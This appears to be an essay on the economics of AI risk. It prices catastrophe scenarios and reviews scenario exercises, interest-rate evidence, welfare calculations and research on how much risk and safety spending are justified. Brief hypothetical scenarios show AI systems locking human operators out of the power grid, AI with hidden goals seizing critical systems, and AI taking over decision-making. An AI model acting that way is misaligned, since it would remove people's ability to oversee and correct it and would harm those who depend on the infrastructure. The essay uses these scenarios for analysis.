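One of the 12 concerns electricity. Power companies hand control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and some of them lock out the human operators. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months. The cost is

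$$\text{cost} = \text{electricity not delivered} \times \text{value of each unit}$$

The two economies buy about 6,570 terawatt-hours a year, so 5 per cent of three months' supply is roughly 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss is $0.82 trillion. In the worse case, 246 million megawatt-hours go undelivered at $15,000 each, a loss of $3.69 trillion. The two losses average $2.26 trillion.

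The value of each unit of electricity is the most doubtful number, because it comes from research on outages of 8 to 16 hours. The European and American economies produce only about $7,500 of goods and services for each megawatt-hour they buy, but a sudden cut can easily cost more than that because an hour without power may spoil a whole day's production. Over three months, the cost could be lower if power companies learned to cut off the least important users first, or much higher if water pumps and food deliveries failed.

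Stix and colleagues priced the other scenarios by finding a past event or an existing estimate that seemed similar.

| Event | Basis of the estimate | Cost ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts in the EU and US | Value of undelivered electricity | 2.26 |
| US–China conflict | Two estimates of the trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan, at 1% and 10% of world GDP | 5.5 |
| Security software paralyses the US | Damage from hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | 13.3 |
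| Long economic dislocation | The 15% fall in world GDP from 1929 to 1932 | 16.7 |
| Human extinction | The world's total wealth, averaged with an older estimate that values a life at $50,000 | 543.5 |

The estimated cost of paralysing the United States is $1.28 trillion if the damage resembles Hurricane Sandy's in New York and New Jersey, but $25.4 trillion if it resembles Hurricane Maria's in Puerto Rico. The conflict estimate excludes the fighting itself. The dislocation estimate covers three years, although the original scenario describes decades of hardship.

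Damage estimates can include events that macroeconomic models leave out, but they usually miss the knock-on effects that those models handle well. The $2.26 trillion estimate, for example, excludes a run on the banks and a fall in share prices. The method is also biased towards disasters whose damage is easy to price. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual loss of human influence because it was too uncertain to put a monetary value on. They also did not estimate how likely any of the events were.

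### Stories about 2030

Scenario exercises can include coups, wars and anything else people can imagine. The organisers usually describe the future AI, and the participants work out what would follow.

In October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for a two-day conference called Threshold 2030. They considered three levels of AI. The most advanced could outperform people at all intellectual work, and participants wrote of unemployment as high as 40 per cent and governments paying everyone a basic income.

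The same people also said what they actually expected by 2030, and their forecasts were close to ordinary trends. They predicted 9 per cent fewer programmers, 6 per cent more doctors, a 2 per cent rise in global unemployment and little change in labour's share of income.

These answers can be consistent, because a small chance of mass unemployment hardly changes a median forecast. But participants may also have relied on past trends because they worried that a forecast of 40 per cent would look foolish. The published summary does not show which explanation is right.

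In June 2026, more than 40 economists, technologists and policy specialists worked through another scenario set in 2030 at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the organisers' account, growth in the scenario had nearly doubled, but underemployment had risen from 8 to 14 per cent, including among graduates. Policymakers predicted more unrest, fewer births and inadequate retraining schemes.

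The exercise shows what experienced people think would happen if underemployment reached 14 per cent. It is not evidence that underemployment will reach that level, because the scenario assumed the figure. Participants thought the country would be in serious trouble in this imaginary 2030, even though its GDP statistics would look excellent.

The Windfall Trust held a follow-up in July with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a "Slow" and a "Fast" scenario for 2030, from which participants worked backwards to decide what to do in 2026. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that many of them doubted their solutions were strong enough for the fast scenario. Some also opposed giving the government shares in leading AI companies.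 These exercises are probably best at finding such weaknesses.

### How the stories are chosen

Scenario designers choose which outcomes to include, even when a set of scenarios looks like a survey of everything that might happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each. The Brussels think tank began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

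One discarded combination had powerful AI models that anyone could download, but no large-scale misuse. The Centre for Future Generations says it dropped it "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. Excluding that pair of answers to two of the nine questions removes a quarter of all combinations. Counting the remaining stories would therefore exaggerate the danger of downloadable models.

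The centre also left a global economic crisis out of its nine main factors because it expected a crisis to matter mostly by reducing funding for AI developers. Crashes still appear in the stories. In the "bright winter" ending, a huge training run in 2027 produces only a modest improvement, AI shares plunge and many start-ups close. Cheap AI is nonetheless part of everyday life by 2029.

Britain's Government Office for Science uses a similar method with a finer scale. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. The five scenarios replace those in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which included one called "AI Disappoints". For the earlier set, the office reduced 32 combinations to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

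Several of the new scenarios resemble the outcomes compared here:

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of intellectual tasks | A market correction in 2028 tightens credit and slows British growth, without a recession |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but the best models are widely available | Shares in leading developers fall in 2028, and cyberattacks disrupt infrastructure |
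| Transformation Economy | Able to do most remote work | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and weak demand cancels almost all the expected growth |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all intellectual tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems |

In the fifth scenario, Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. The British economy could then grow by as much as a third during the 2030s, which is only about 2.9 per cent a year.

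All five scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new in response, because officials want to use them to test policies. That makes them unsuitable as forecasts, since a government facing mass unemployment would almost certainly act. The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations both declined to say how likely their scenarios are.

### Why a vivid story seems likely

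Readers tend to supply the missing probabilities themselves, and detail misleads them. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high.

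An invasion and a break in relations cannot be more likely together than the break alone, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause. Detail has the same effect in stories about AI. A market correction in Britain in 2028, with failed start-ups and a recovery, is less likely than a market correction in Britain by 2030, but it feels more real.

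Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 can combine in 15,625 ways, so any exact combination is very unlikely. It is more useful to estimate how likely a broadly similar outcome is, ideally before reading the story. People can also wrongly dismiss a danger because nobody has written a good story about it.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have money at stake, so their trades might reflect their beliefs more accurately than their answers to a questionnaire. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the real, or after-inflation, interest rate is the best place to look for those beliefs.

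People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many of them save less or borrow more, lenders can charge a higher rate. A standard formula is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. With an allowance for extinction, it is approximately

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + p$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ people's impatience, $g$ the expected yearly growth of consumption and $p$ the yearly chance of extinction. The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

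If $\rho$ is 0.5 per cent, $\gamma$ is 2 and $g$ is 1 per cent, the real interest rate is 2.5 per cent when there is no risk of extinction. It rises to 20.5 per cent if investors come to expect growth of 10 per cent a year, and to 4.5 per cent if they still expect 1 per cent growth but see a 2 per cent chance of extinction every year.

The formula is therefore much more useful for detecting an expected boom than an expected extinction. A 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction adds up to a 45 per cent chance within 30 years, yet it raises the interest rate no more than one additional percentage point of growth would. LEAP's median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress. Even if every investor accepted that estimate and expected the catastrophe to kill everyone, the rate would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points.

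The prospect of a disaster with survivors instead lowers interest rates. People who expect to be poor want savings to fall back on, so they accept a lower rate as long as they believe someone will repay them. Expected stagnation also lowers the rate, from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent in the example if growth falls to zero. A low rate could therefore mean that investors expect stagnation, or that they fear war and famine.

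Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results when they estimated real rates using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), they had pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

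### What bonds did when new models came out

In the first large test of the idea, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had led investors to expect a boom or extinction, long-term interest rates should have risen. Instead, they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

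Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same years and found that the falls were unlikely to be due to chance. The falls were largest after releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

Under the Ramsey rule with $\gamma = 2$, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs savings. Either change would be an odd response to evidence of faster progress, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which the rule is too simple.

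Interest rates could stay low despite rapid growth if the gains go to a minority. In the earlier example, workers who expect AI to reduce their income by 1 per cent a year would accept a real return of minus 1.5 per cent in order to have some savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University that allows for such differences between households. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), rates rise because households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. Economists cannot tell from interest rates what investors believe about AI until they know which kind of model is right.

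Interest rates could also fall without any drop in expected growth if AI shifted income to wealthy savers, or if it made government bonds safer by improving public finances.

The general level of interest rates does not help much either. By many estimates, the neutral real rate, which neither speeds up nor slows the economy, has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", added up the changes in this rate in the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Unless investors learned about AI mostly on other days, something other than the effect Chow and colleagues predicted must have caused the rise. News about government borrowing explained only about a fifth of it.

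Share prices are even harder to interpret. A boom should raise profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make future profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out. People may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which an AI system wrote except for the preface, shows that this demand could make the shares expensive. A high share price could therefore reflect fear of job losses as much as optimism about profits.

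Technology companies' spending also gives some indication of what they expect from AI. Windfall Trust describes a calculation by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who assumed that these firms build data centres until another one would earn no profit. On that assumption, the firms' plans make sense only if they expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 per cent, which would make US GDP at least 5 per cent higher by 2030. The firms may be building too much. The Wachters' model also covers only the benefits of AI, so it doesn't show whether the firms fear a catastrophe.

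### Insurance that nobody could collect

Investors can insure against an ordinary crash by buying an option that pays if share prices fall by, say, 20 per cent. The option's price rises as they become more worried. In a worse crisis, the seller may be unable to pay. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments, and in September 2008 it needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve to survive. The buyers got their money because the US government was still able to rescue AIG.

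A contract that paid $1 million on the day civilisation collapsed would be worth almost nothing now, even to someone who thought collapse was likely, because there might be no seller to pay out, no court to enforce the contract and nothing to buy with the money.

Andrews and Farboodi show why comparing different investments doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one bond will certainly pay in 2050 and is worth $50 today, while another pays only if growth is high and is worth $20. If investors then see a 10 per cent chance of extinction before 2050, the prices fall to $45 and $18, but the first bond is still worth two and a half times as much as the second. The relative price therefore reflects what investors expect if humanity survives, but not how likely they think survival is.

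People who expect the world to end can profit by borrowing money they expect never to repay. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This was equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If enough people borrowed on such terms, they would push up interest rates. Using the Ramsey rule to infer fear of extinction from interest rates depends on this effect. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and few people would risk bankruptcy in old age to bet on a disaster.

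Market prices also give little weight to people with little money. A famine among people who own no shares or bonds might barely affect prices on Wall Street, and a dictatorship that paid its debts on time could have low interest rates and a thriving stock exchange.

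## What each outcome would cost in common units

A market crash loses people money, slow growth leaves them poorer than they would otherwise have become, and a famine kills many of them. To compare such different losses, economists estimate what permanent cut in consumption, meaning spending on goods and services, would be equally bad. This cut is called a consumption equivalent. If an outcome has a consumption equivalent of 10 per cent, people would be as willing to live through it as to give up a tenth of their spending every year for ever.

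### From money to welfare

The simplest common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which a person's welfare in any year is the natural logarithm of their consumption. Equal percentage losses then reduce welfare equally. Dropping from $40,000 a year to $20,000 is as bad as dropping from $20,000 to $10,000, although the first is twice as large in dollars. Future losses also count for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss 23 years from now counts about half as much as the same loss today.

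Let $\ell_t$ be the fall in the logarithm of consumption in year $t$, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The overall loss is an average of these yearly falls, with less weight on later years:

$$L = \rho \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, \ell_t \, dt$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. A permanent cut in consumption by a fraction $\lambda$ lowers the logarithm by $-\ln(1-\lambda)$ every year, so the consumption equivalent is

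$$\lambda = 1 - e^{-L}$$

For small losses, $\lambda$ and $L$ are almost the same number.

### Four outcomes on one scale

Ordinary volatility comes first. Suppose consumption alternates between 3.2 per cent above its trend and 3.2 per cent below. A good year raises the logarithm by 0.0315 and a bad year lowers it by 0.0325, so the bad years slightly outweigh the good ones. The average loss is half the variance of log consumption:

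$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

Robert Lucas's *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003) found that the standard deviation of US log consumption around its trend was 0.032 between 1947 and 2001, which puts the cost of that volatility at about 0.05 per cent of consumption.

A crash that lowers consumption by 5 per cent for three years, followed by a full recovery, lowers the logarithm by 0.051 while it lasts. The first three years carry a share $1 - e^{-3\rho}$, or 8.6 per cent, of the total weight. The loss is

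$$L = -\ln(0.95)\,(1 - e^{-3\rho}) \approx 0.0044$$

If growth is permanently lower by $\Delta g$, the gap in log consumption is $\Delta g$ after one year, $2\Delta g$ after two, and so on. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the weighted average year lies $1/\rho$, or 33 years, in the future. A one-point slowdown therefore costs

$$L = \frac{\Delta g}{\rho} = \frac{0.01}{0.03} \approx 0.33$$

For a collapse, suppose that every year there is a chance $p$ that consumption halves and never regains the lost ground. A halving lowers the logarithm by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. On average, the risk lowers log consumption by $0.69p$ a year, exactly as if growth were lower by that amount:

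$$L = \frac{0.69\,p}{\rho}$$

A 10 per cent chance of collapse by 2100 works out at about 0.14 per cent a year. The 10 per cent figure matches LEAP's median for an AI-caused global catastrophe under rapid progress.

| Outcome | Consumption equivalent | Yearly cost to someone who spends $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volatility | 0.05% | $26 |
| Consumption 5% lower for three years | 0.44% | $220 |
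| 10% chance by 2100 that consumption halves | 3.2% | $1,600 |
| Growth one point lower for ever | 28% | $14,200 |

The risk of collapse would have to reach 1.44 per cent a year to be as bad as the slowdown. At that rate, the chance of at least one halving by 2100 is about two in three. (If consumption could halve only once, the yearly risk would have to be 2.8 per cent.)

### What makes slow growth so expensive

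The effect of a slowdown compounds, so after about 70 years of growth one percentage point slower, people consume half of what they otherwise would have, and the damage matches that of the collapse. Under log utility, missing a doubling is exactly as bad as losing half of what people already have. That is hard to accept fully, because nobody has gone hungry, and people whose incomes grow by 1 per cent a year instead of 2 still end up twice as rich as their great-grandparents.

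The slowdown in the table is also certain and permanent. If growth were instead one percentage point lower for ten years and then returned to normal, without the economy ever catching up, the cost would drop to 8.3 per cent. If this decade of stagnation had only a 30 per cent chance of happening, the cost would be 2.6 per cent, less than the cost of the one-in-ten risk of collapse.

Permanence matters just as much for a crash. If the 5 per cent fall never reversed, the loss would be 5 per cent, eleven times the loss from a three-year fall. A crash that only makes people postpone buying a new car is therefore a small loss, but one that permanently damages banks or skills is much more serious.

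So neither catastrophe nor stagnation is automatically the worst prospect, because the comparison depends on how likely each is and when stagnation would end, as well as on the size of the catastrophe.

### Higher risk aversion

Log utility assumes fairly mild risk aversion. A more general form is

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the same number as in the Ramsey rule for interest rates, and log utility is the case where it equals 1. Lucas gives 1 to 4 as the range that economists use. A higher $\gamma$ makes losses hurt poor people more and rich people less. It now matters how rich people will be when the loss arrives, so the calculation needs a normal growth rate, $g$, here 2 per cent a year.

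Define $D = \rho + (\gamma - 1)g$, which takes into account that people will be richer later. For $\gamma$ above 1, the cost of slower growth follows from

$$(1-\lambda)^{\gamma-1} = 1 - \frac{(\gamma-1)\,\Delta g}{D}$$

and the cost of a yearly risk that consumption halves from

$$(1-\lambda)^{\gamma-1} = 1 - \frac{p\,(2^{\gamma-1}-1)}{D}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $D$ is 5 per cent, so the slowdown costs 0.01 divided by 0.05, or 20 per cent. The cost of volatility becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$.

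| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volatility | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Consumption 5% lower for three years | 0.44% | 0.73% | 1.3% |
| 10% chance by 2100 that consumption halves | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Growth one point lower for ever | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Yearly risk of halving that is as bad as the slowdown | 1.44% | 1.0% | 0.43% |

As $\gamma$ rises, slower growth matters less because it mostly deprives people who would have been rich anyway. The loss from a possible halving changes surprisingly little. A halving hurts more when $\gamma$ is higher, but it would probably come decades from now, when people would be richer and further from poverty.

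The depth of the collapse matters more. If consumption fell by 90 per cent instead of 50, the one-in-ten risk would cost 10 per cent with log utility and 26 per cent with $\gamma = 2$, which is more than the slowdown would cost. With $\gamma = 4$ the formula has no finite answer, and people would give up almost anything to avoid the risk.

### Counting the dead

The calculation so far assumes that everyone survives, but a collapse that halves world consumption would very likely kill people too. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that deaths change the total so much because a person who dies loses all of their welfare, rather than the part they would lose from lower consumption.

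To include deaths, economists need to know how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones starts from the value American policymakers put on the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, roughly $10 million. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. With log utility, losing a year of life therefore lowers utility by 6 units, while living through that year on half the usual consumption lowers it by 0.69, so one death is as bad as halving the consumption of almost nine people.

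If a catastrophe kills a fraction $d$ of the population and halves the consumption of everyone else, the yearly loss per person is initially

$$\ell = 6d + 0.69\,(1-d)$$

If a tenth of the population dies, the figure is 1.22, and the deaths account for about half of it.

The next table gives the cost of a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe by 2100, for a range of death tolls. It assumes that each catastrophe can happen only once, that the population never makes up its losses, and that the value placed on a life rises as people get richer.

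| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption halves, nobody dies | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Consumption halves, a tenth of people die | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Consumption halves, half of people die | 17% | 21% |
| Everyone dies | 28% | 33% |
| For comparison: growth one point lower for ever | 28% | 20% |

With log utility, a one-in-ten chance of extinction is almost exactly as bad as the permanent slowdown. With $\gamma = 2$, the extinction risk is much worse, and even a catastrophe that half of humanity survives is slightly worse than the slowdown. A lower discount rate also makes the extinction risk worse relative to the slowdown. At 1 per cent and with log utility, the loss is 70 per cent from the extinction risk and 63 per cent from the slowdown.

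These figures include people who would never be born as well as those who die. Counting only the victims' own lost years, about 40 each, would lower the estimated cost of the deaths by roughly 30 per cent.

Jones's figure for the value of life is also a problem, because it comes from Americans and most victims of a global famine would be much poorer. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula implies that life is worth nothing to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. A large share of humanity lives on less than that, and these people evidently value their lives. The formula may be reasonable for small changes in American incomes, but not for a famine.

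Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, apply similar reasoning to pandemics. They convert deaths into an equivalent drop in consumption and find that people should be willing to give up 10 per cent or more of their consumption every year to avoid major pandemics. This includes the value of avoiding the economic slump a pandemic can cause.

### Whether ordinary volatility is really so cheap

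Lucas first estimated the cost of volatility in a 1987 book, where he also calculated that cutting growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year would cost about 20 per cent of consumption, hundreds of times as much as ordinary business cycles. He concluded that governments had far more to gain from raising long-run income than from smoothing recessions. For example, he estimated that ending steady inflation of 10 per cent a year would be worth about 1 per cent of income, some twenty times as much as removing every fluctuation.

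Lucas thought the cost of volatility was unlikely to exceed 0.1 per cent. Critics have tried to raise this estimate by changing almost every part of the calculation, and Barlevy (2005) surveyed their many attempts.

One estimate of the cost of volatility starts from share returns. American shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds. If that gap is purely a reward for risk, investors must be extraordinarily risk-averse. Thomas Tallarini set risk aversion at about 100 to match the gap and found that volatility costs 10 per cent of consumption. Lucas replied that nobody has found such high risk aversion anywhere else. People with a risk aversion of 100 would not accept large deductibles on their insurance or buy lottery tickets. That seems a good reason to distrust the 10 per cent estimate.

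Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann also used share prices, but separated short fluctuations from long ones. They estimated that removing all uncertainty about consumption would be worth around 30 per cent, while removing only cycles of eight years or less would be worth 0.3 per cent. Even investors who hate risk seem to care mainly about where the economy will be in several decades. This supports Lucas on recessions, but suggests that he left out the more harmful long-term uncertainty.

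A recession that lowers total consumption by 2 per cent may put a few people out of work and leave others unaffected, so the average can hide a great deal of suffering. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled an economy in which people could not fully insure themselves against unemployment. Ending business cycles was worth only 0.1 per cent of consumption on average, but 4 per cent to unemployed people with little wealth. Some of the very rich also gained, by as much as 2 per cent, while many households in the middle lost. If a bad year makes workers' long-term prospects more uncertain, the average gain from ending business cycles is larger. Kjetil Storesletten, Chris Telmer and Amir Yaron estimated it at 0.6 per cent with a risk aversion of 2 and 2.5 per cent with a risk aversion of 4.

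Recessions may also lower average output. Lucas's formula assumes that booms and slumps cancel out, apart from people's dislike of risk. Gali, Gertler and Lopez Salido (2007) found in *Markups Gaps and the Welfare Costs of Business Cycles* that society loses more when employment falls below its natural level than it gains when employment rises equally far above it.

The objection that matters most for an AI crash is that volatility could slow growth itself. Gadi Barlevy's *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* argues that fluctuations can reduce growth even if they do not change the starting level of consumption. A company that hires researchers in good years and dismisses them in bad ones may learn less than if it had employed the same average number steadily. Barlevy's estimates of the cost reach 7 per cent of consumption. Lucas found the idea promising but pointed out that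 the result depends on how much less effective uneven investment is than steady investment, and there is little evidence on this.

The ranking is sensitive to whether volatility slows growth. If repeated AI booms and crashes lowered growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the cost with log utility would be 3.3 per cent. That is about 65 times Lucas's estimate and slightly more than the cost of a one-in-ten chance that consumption halves by 2100.

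Lucas's data also begin in 1947, after the Great Depression and the war. In January 2003, less than five years before the financial crisis began, he said that economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions "for all practical purposes". His 0.05 per cent is a fair estimate of the cost of mild recessions, but it does not measure the cost of one that turns into a depression.

### The cost of rare disasters

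In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009), Robert Barro put depressions and wars back into the calculation. He chose a risk aversion of 3 to 4 because that range is enough to explain the high returns on shares once rare disasters are included. He found that society would willingly give up about 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, but much less to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

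The log formula gives a similar answer without assuming an unusual fear of risk. With the 3.5 per cent yearly risk and 21 per cent average fall in Barro and Ursúa's data, crises would cost 24 per cent of consumption if countries never regained the lost ground, and 12 per cent if they immediately regained half of it. These crises are much smaller than a halving of consumption, but they cost more because they are so much more frequent.

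Barro's 20 per cent is the cost of all such disasters, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Only an increase in risk caused by AI should count as a cost of AI, and if AI made wars or depressions less likely, that should count as a benefit.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

People who fear stagnation want AI to raise growth, but the same AI might cause a catastrophe. Charles Jones calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that growth.

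In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a yearly risk $\delta$ that everyone dies. Running it for another year gains $g$ in consumption and loses, on average, $\delta$ times the value of a year of life, $v$. Society should therefore continue as long as

$$\delta\, v \leq g$$

If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With log utility that value rises slowly, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before they stop. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life ($\delta v$) is already 12 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which they should stop.

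With $\gamma = 2$ and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, people stop after four and a half years. By then they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. More wealth would add too little to their welfare to justify further risk.

In a second model, Jones assumes that the risk comes all at once when people first use the technology. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 per cent.

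| What AI delivers if people survive | Close to log utility | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The second row shows why risk aversion matters so much. When $\gamma$ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise welfare above a certain level, and rich people are already fairly close to it. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, even cautious people could reasonably accept more than a one-in-four chance of extinction. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

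Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, accept far less risk. They compare a world that grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover with one in which AI makes all the important decisions and growth might reach 30 per cent. Under their preferred assumptions, a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3 per cent discount rate, a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With log utility, the limit would be 45 per cent.

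In another scenario, AI is safe at first but later causes extinction for certain. The planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. The 42-year result is disturbing because many people alive at the takeover would still be alive at extinction. It follows from giving little weight to later years and enormous value to 30 per cent growth.

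The gap between 0.28 per cent and Jones's results comes largely from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the level needed for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would make sense if someone could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, that multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. Using Jones's value of six and changing nothing else would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 per cent.

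The 16 per cent figure may still be wrong, because Jones bases his value of life on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and they may reasonably care more about the survival of humanity. But the 0.28 per cent figure is much less robust than it looks, and it depends on more than moderate risk aversion.

### What it is worth paying for safety

If people are going to build powerful AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with Covid-19. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people stayed at home. A 1 per cent chance of death from AI is about three times as large as the risk from Covid-19. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000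 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

How much to spend also depends on whether the money works. If $s$ is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more, $\delta$ is the risk, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for $\eta$, 1 per cent for $\delta$ and 180 for $V$, which gives 1.8 per cent. He regards these as cautious figures.

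Jones's full model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade and that enough spending could eliminate half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent. Jones also tried many combinations of assumptions, with the risk ranging from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases it was at least 1 per cent, or roughly $300 billion a year in the United States. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations.

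The best amount is zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective an extra $300 billion would be. There may not be enough researchers to use it well, and much of it could pay for work that companies would have done anyway. A government could reasonably accept Jones's value of life and still start with a much smaller budget, then increase it if the early projects worked.

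Growiec and Prettner get much larger numbers because they estimate the value of removing the risk completely. With log utility, a 3 per cent discount rate and 30 per cent growth, avoiding a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever. An economy growing at 30 per cent would make up for a cut that large in about seven years, but one growing at 2 per cent would take about a century. The estimate therefore makes sense only if AI brings growth that fast.

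Actual spending has been far lower. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Jones's 1 per cent would be $300 billion for the United States alone, about 6,000 times as much.

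## Arguments over which outcome should come first

Modest changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking of these outcomes by consumption equivalents, so the calculation does not settle which is worst. People who think one outcome should clearly come first usually either add something the calculation leaves out, such as the lives of future generations, or object to basing policy on very small probabilities.

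### Future generations

Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. If humanity survives, nearly all of its history is still to come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how many lives that future could contain in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be $10^{16}$ lives of about a century each. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average, 100 million lives.

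Bostrom compared extinction with delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could last for billions of years, a delay in technological development would lose only a small fraction of the future's potential value. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a decade or two of economic stagnation like Japan's would matter very little.

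The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that they would be worth living, and that people today can change the chance of extinction. Many people reject the first assumption. Someone who is never conceived does not miss anything, and the philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people.

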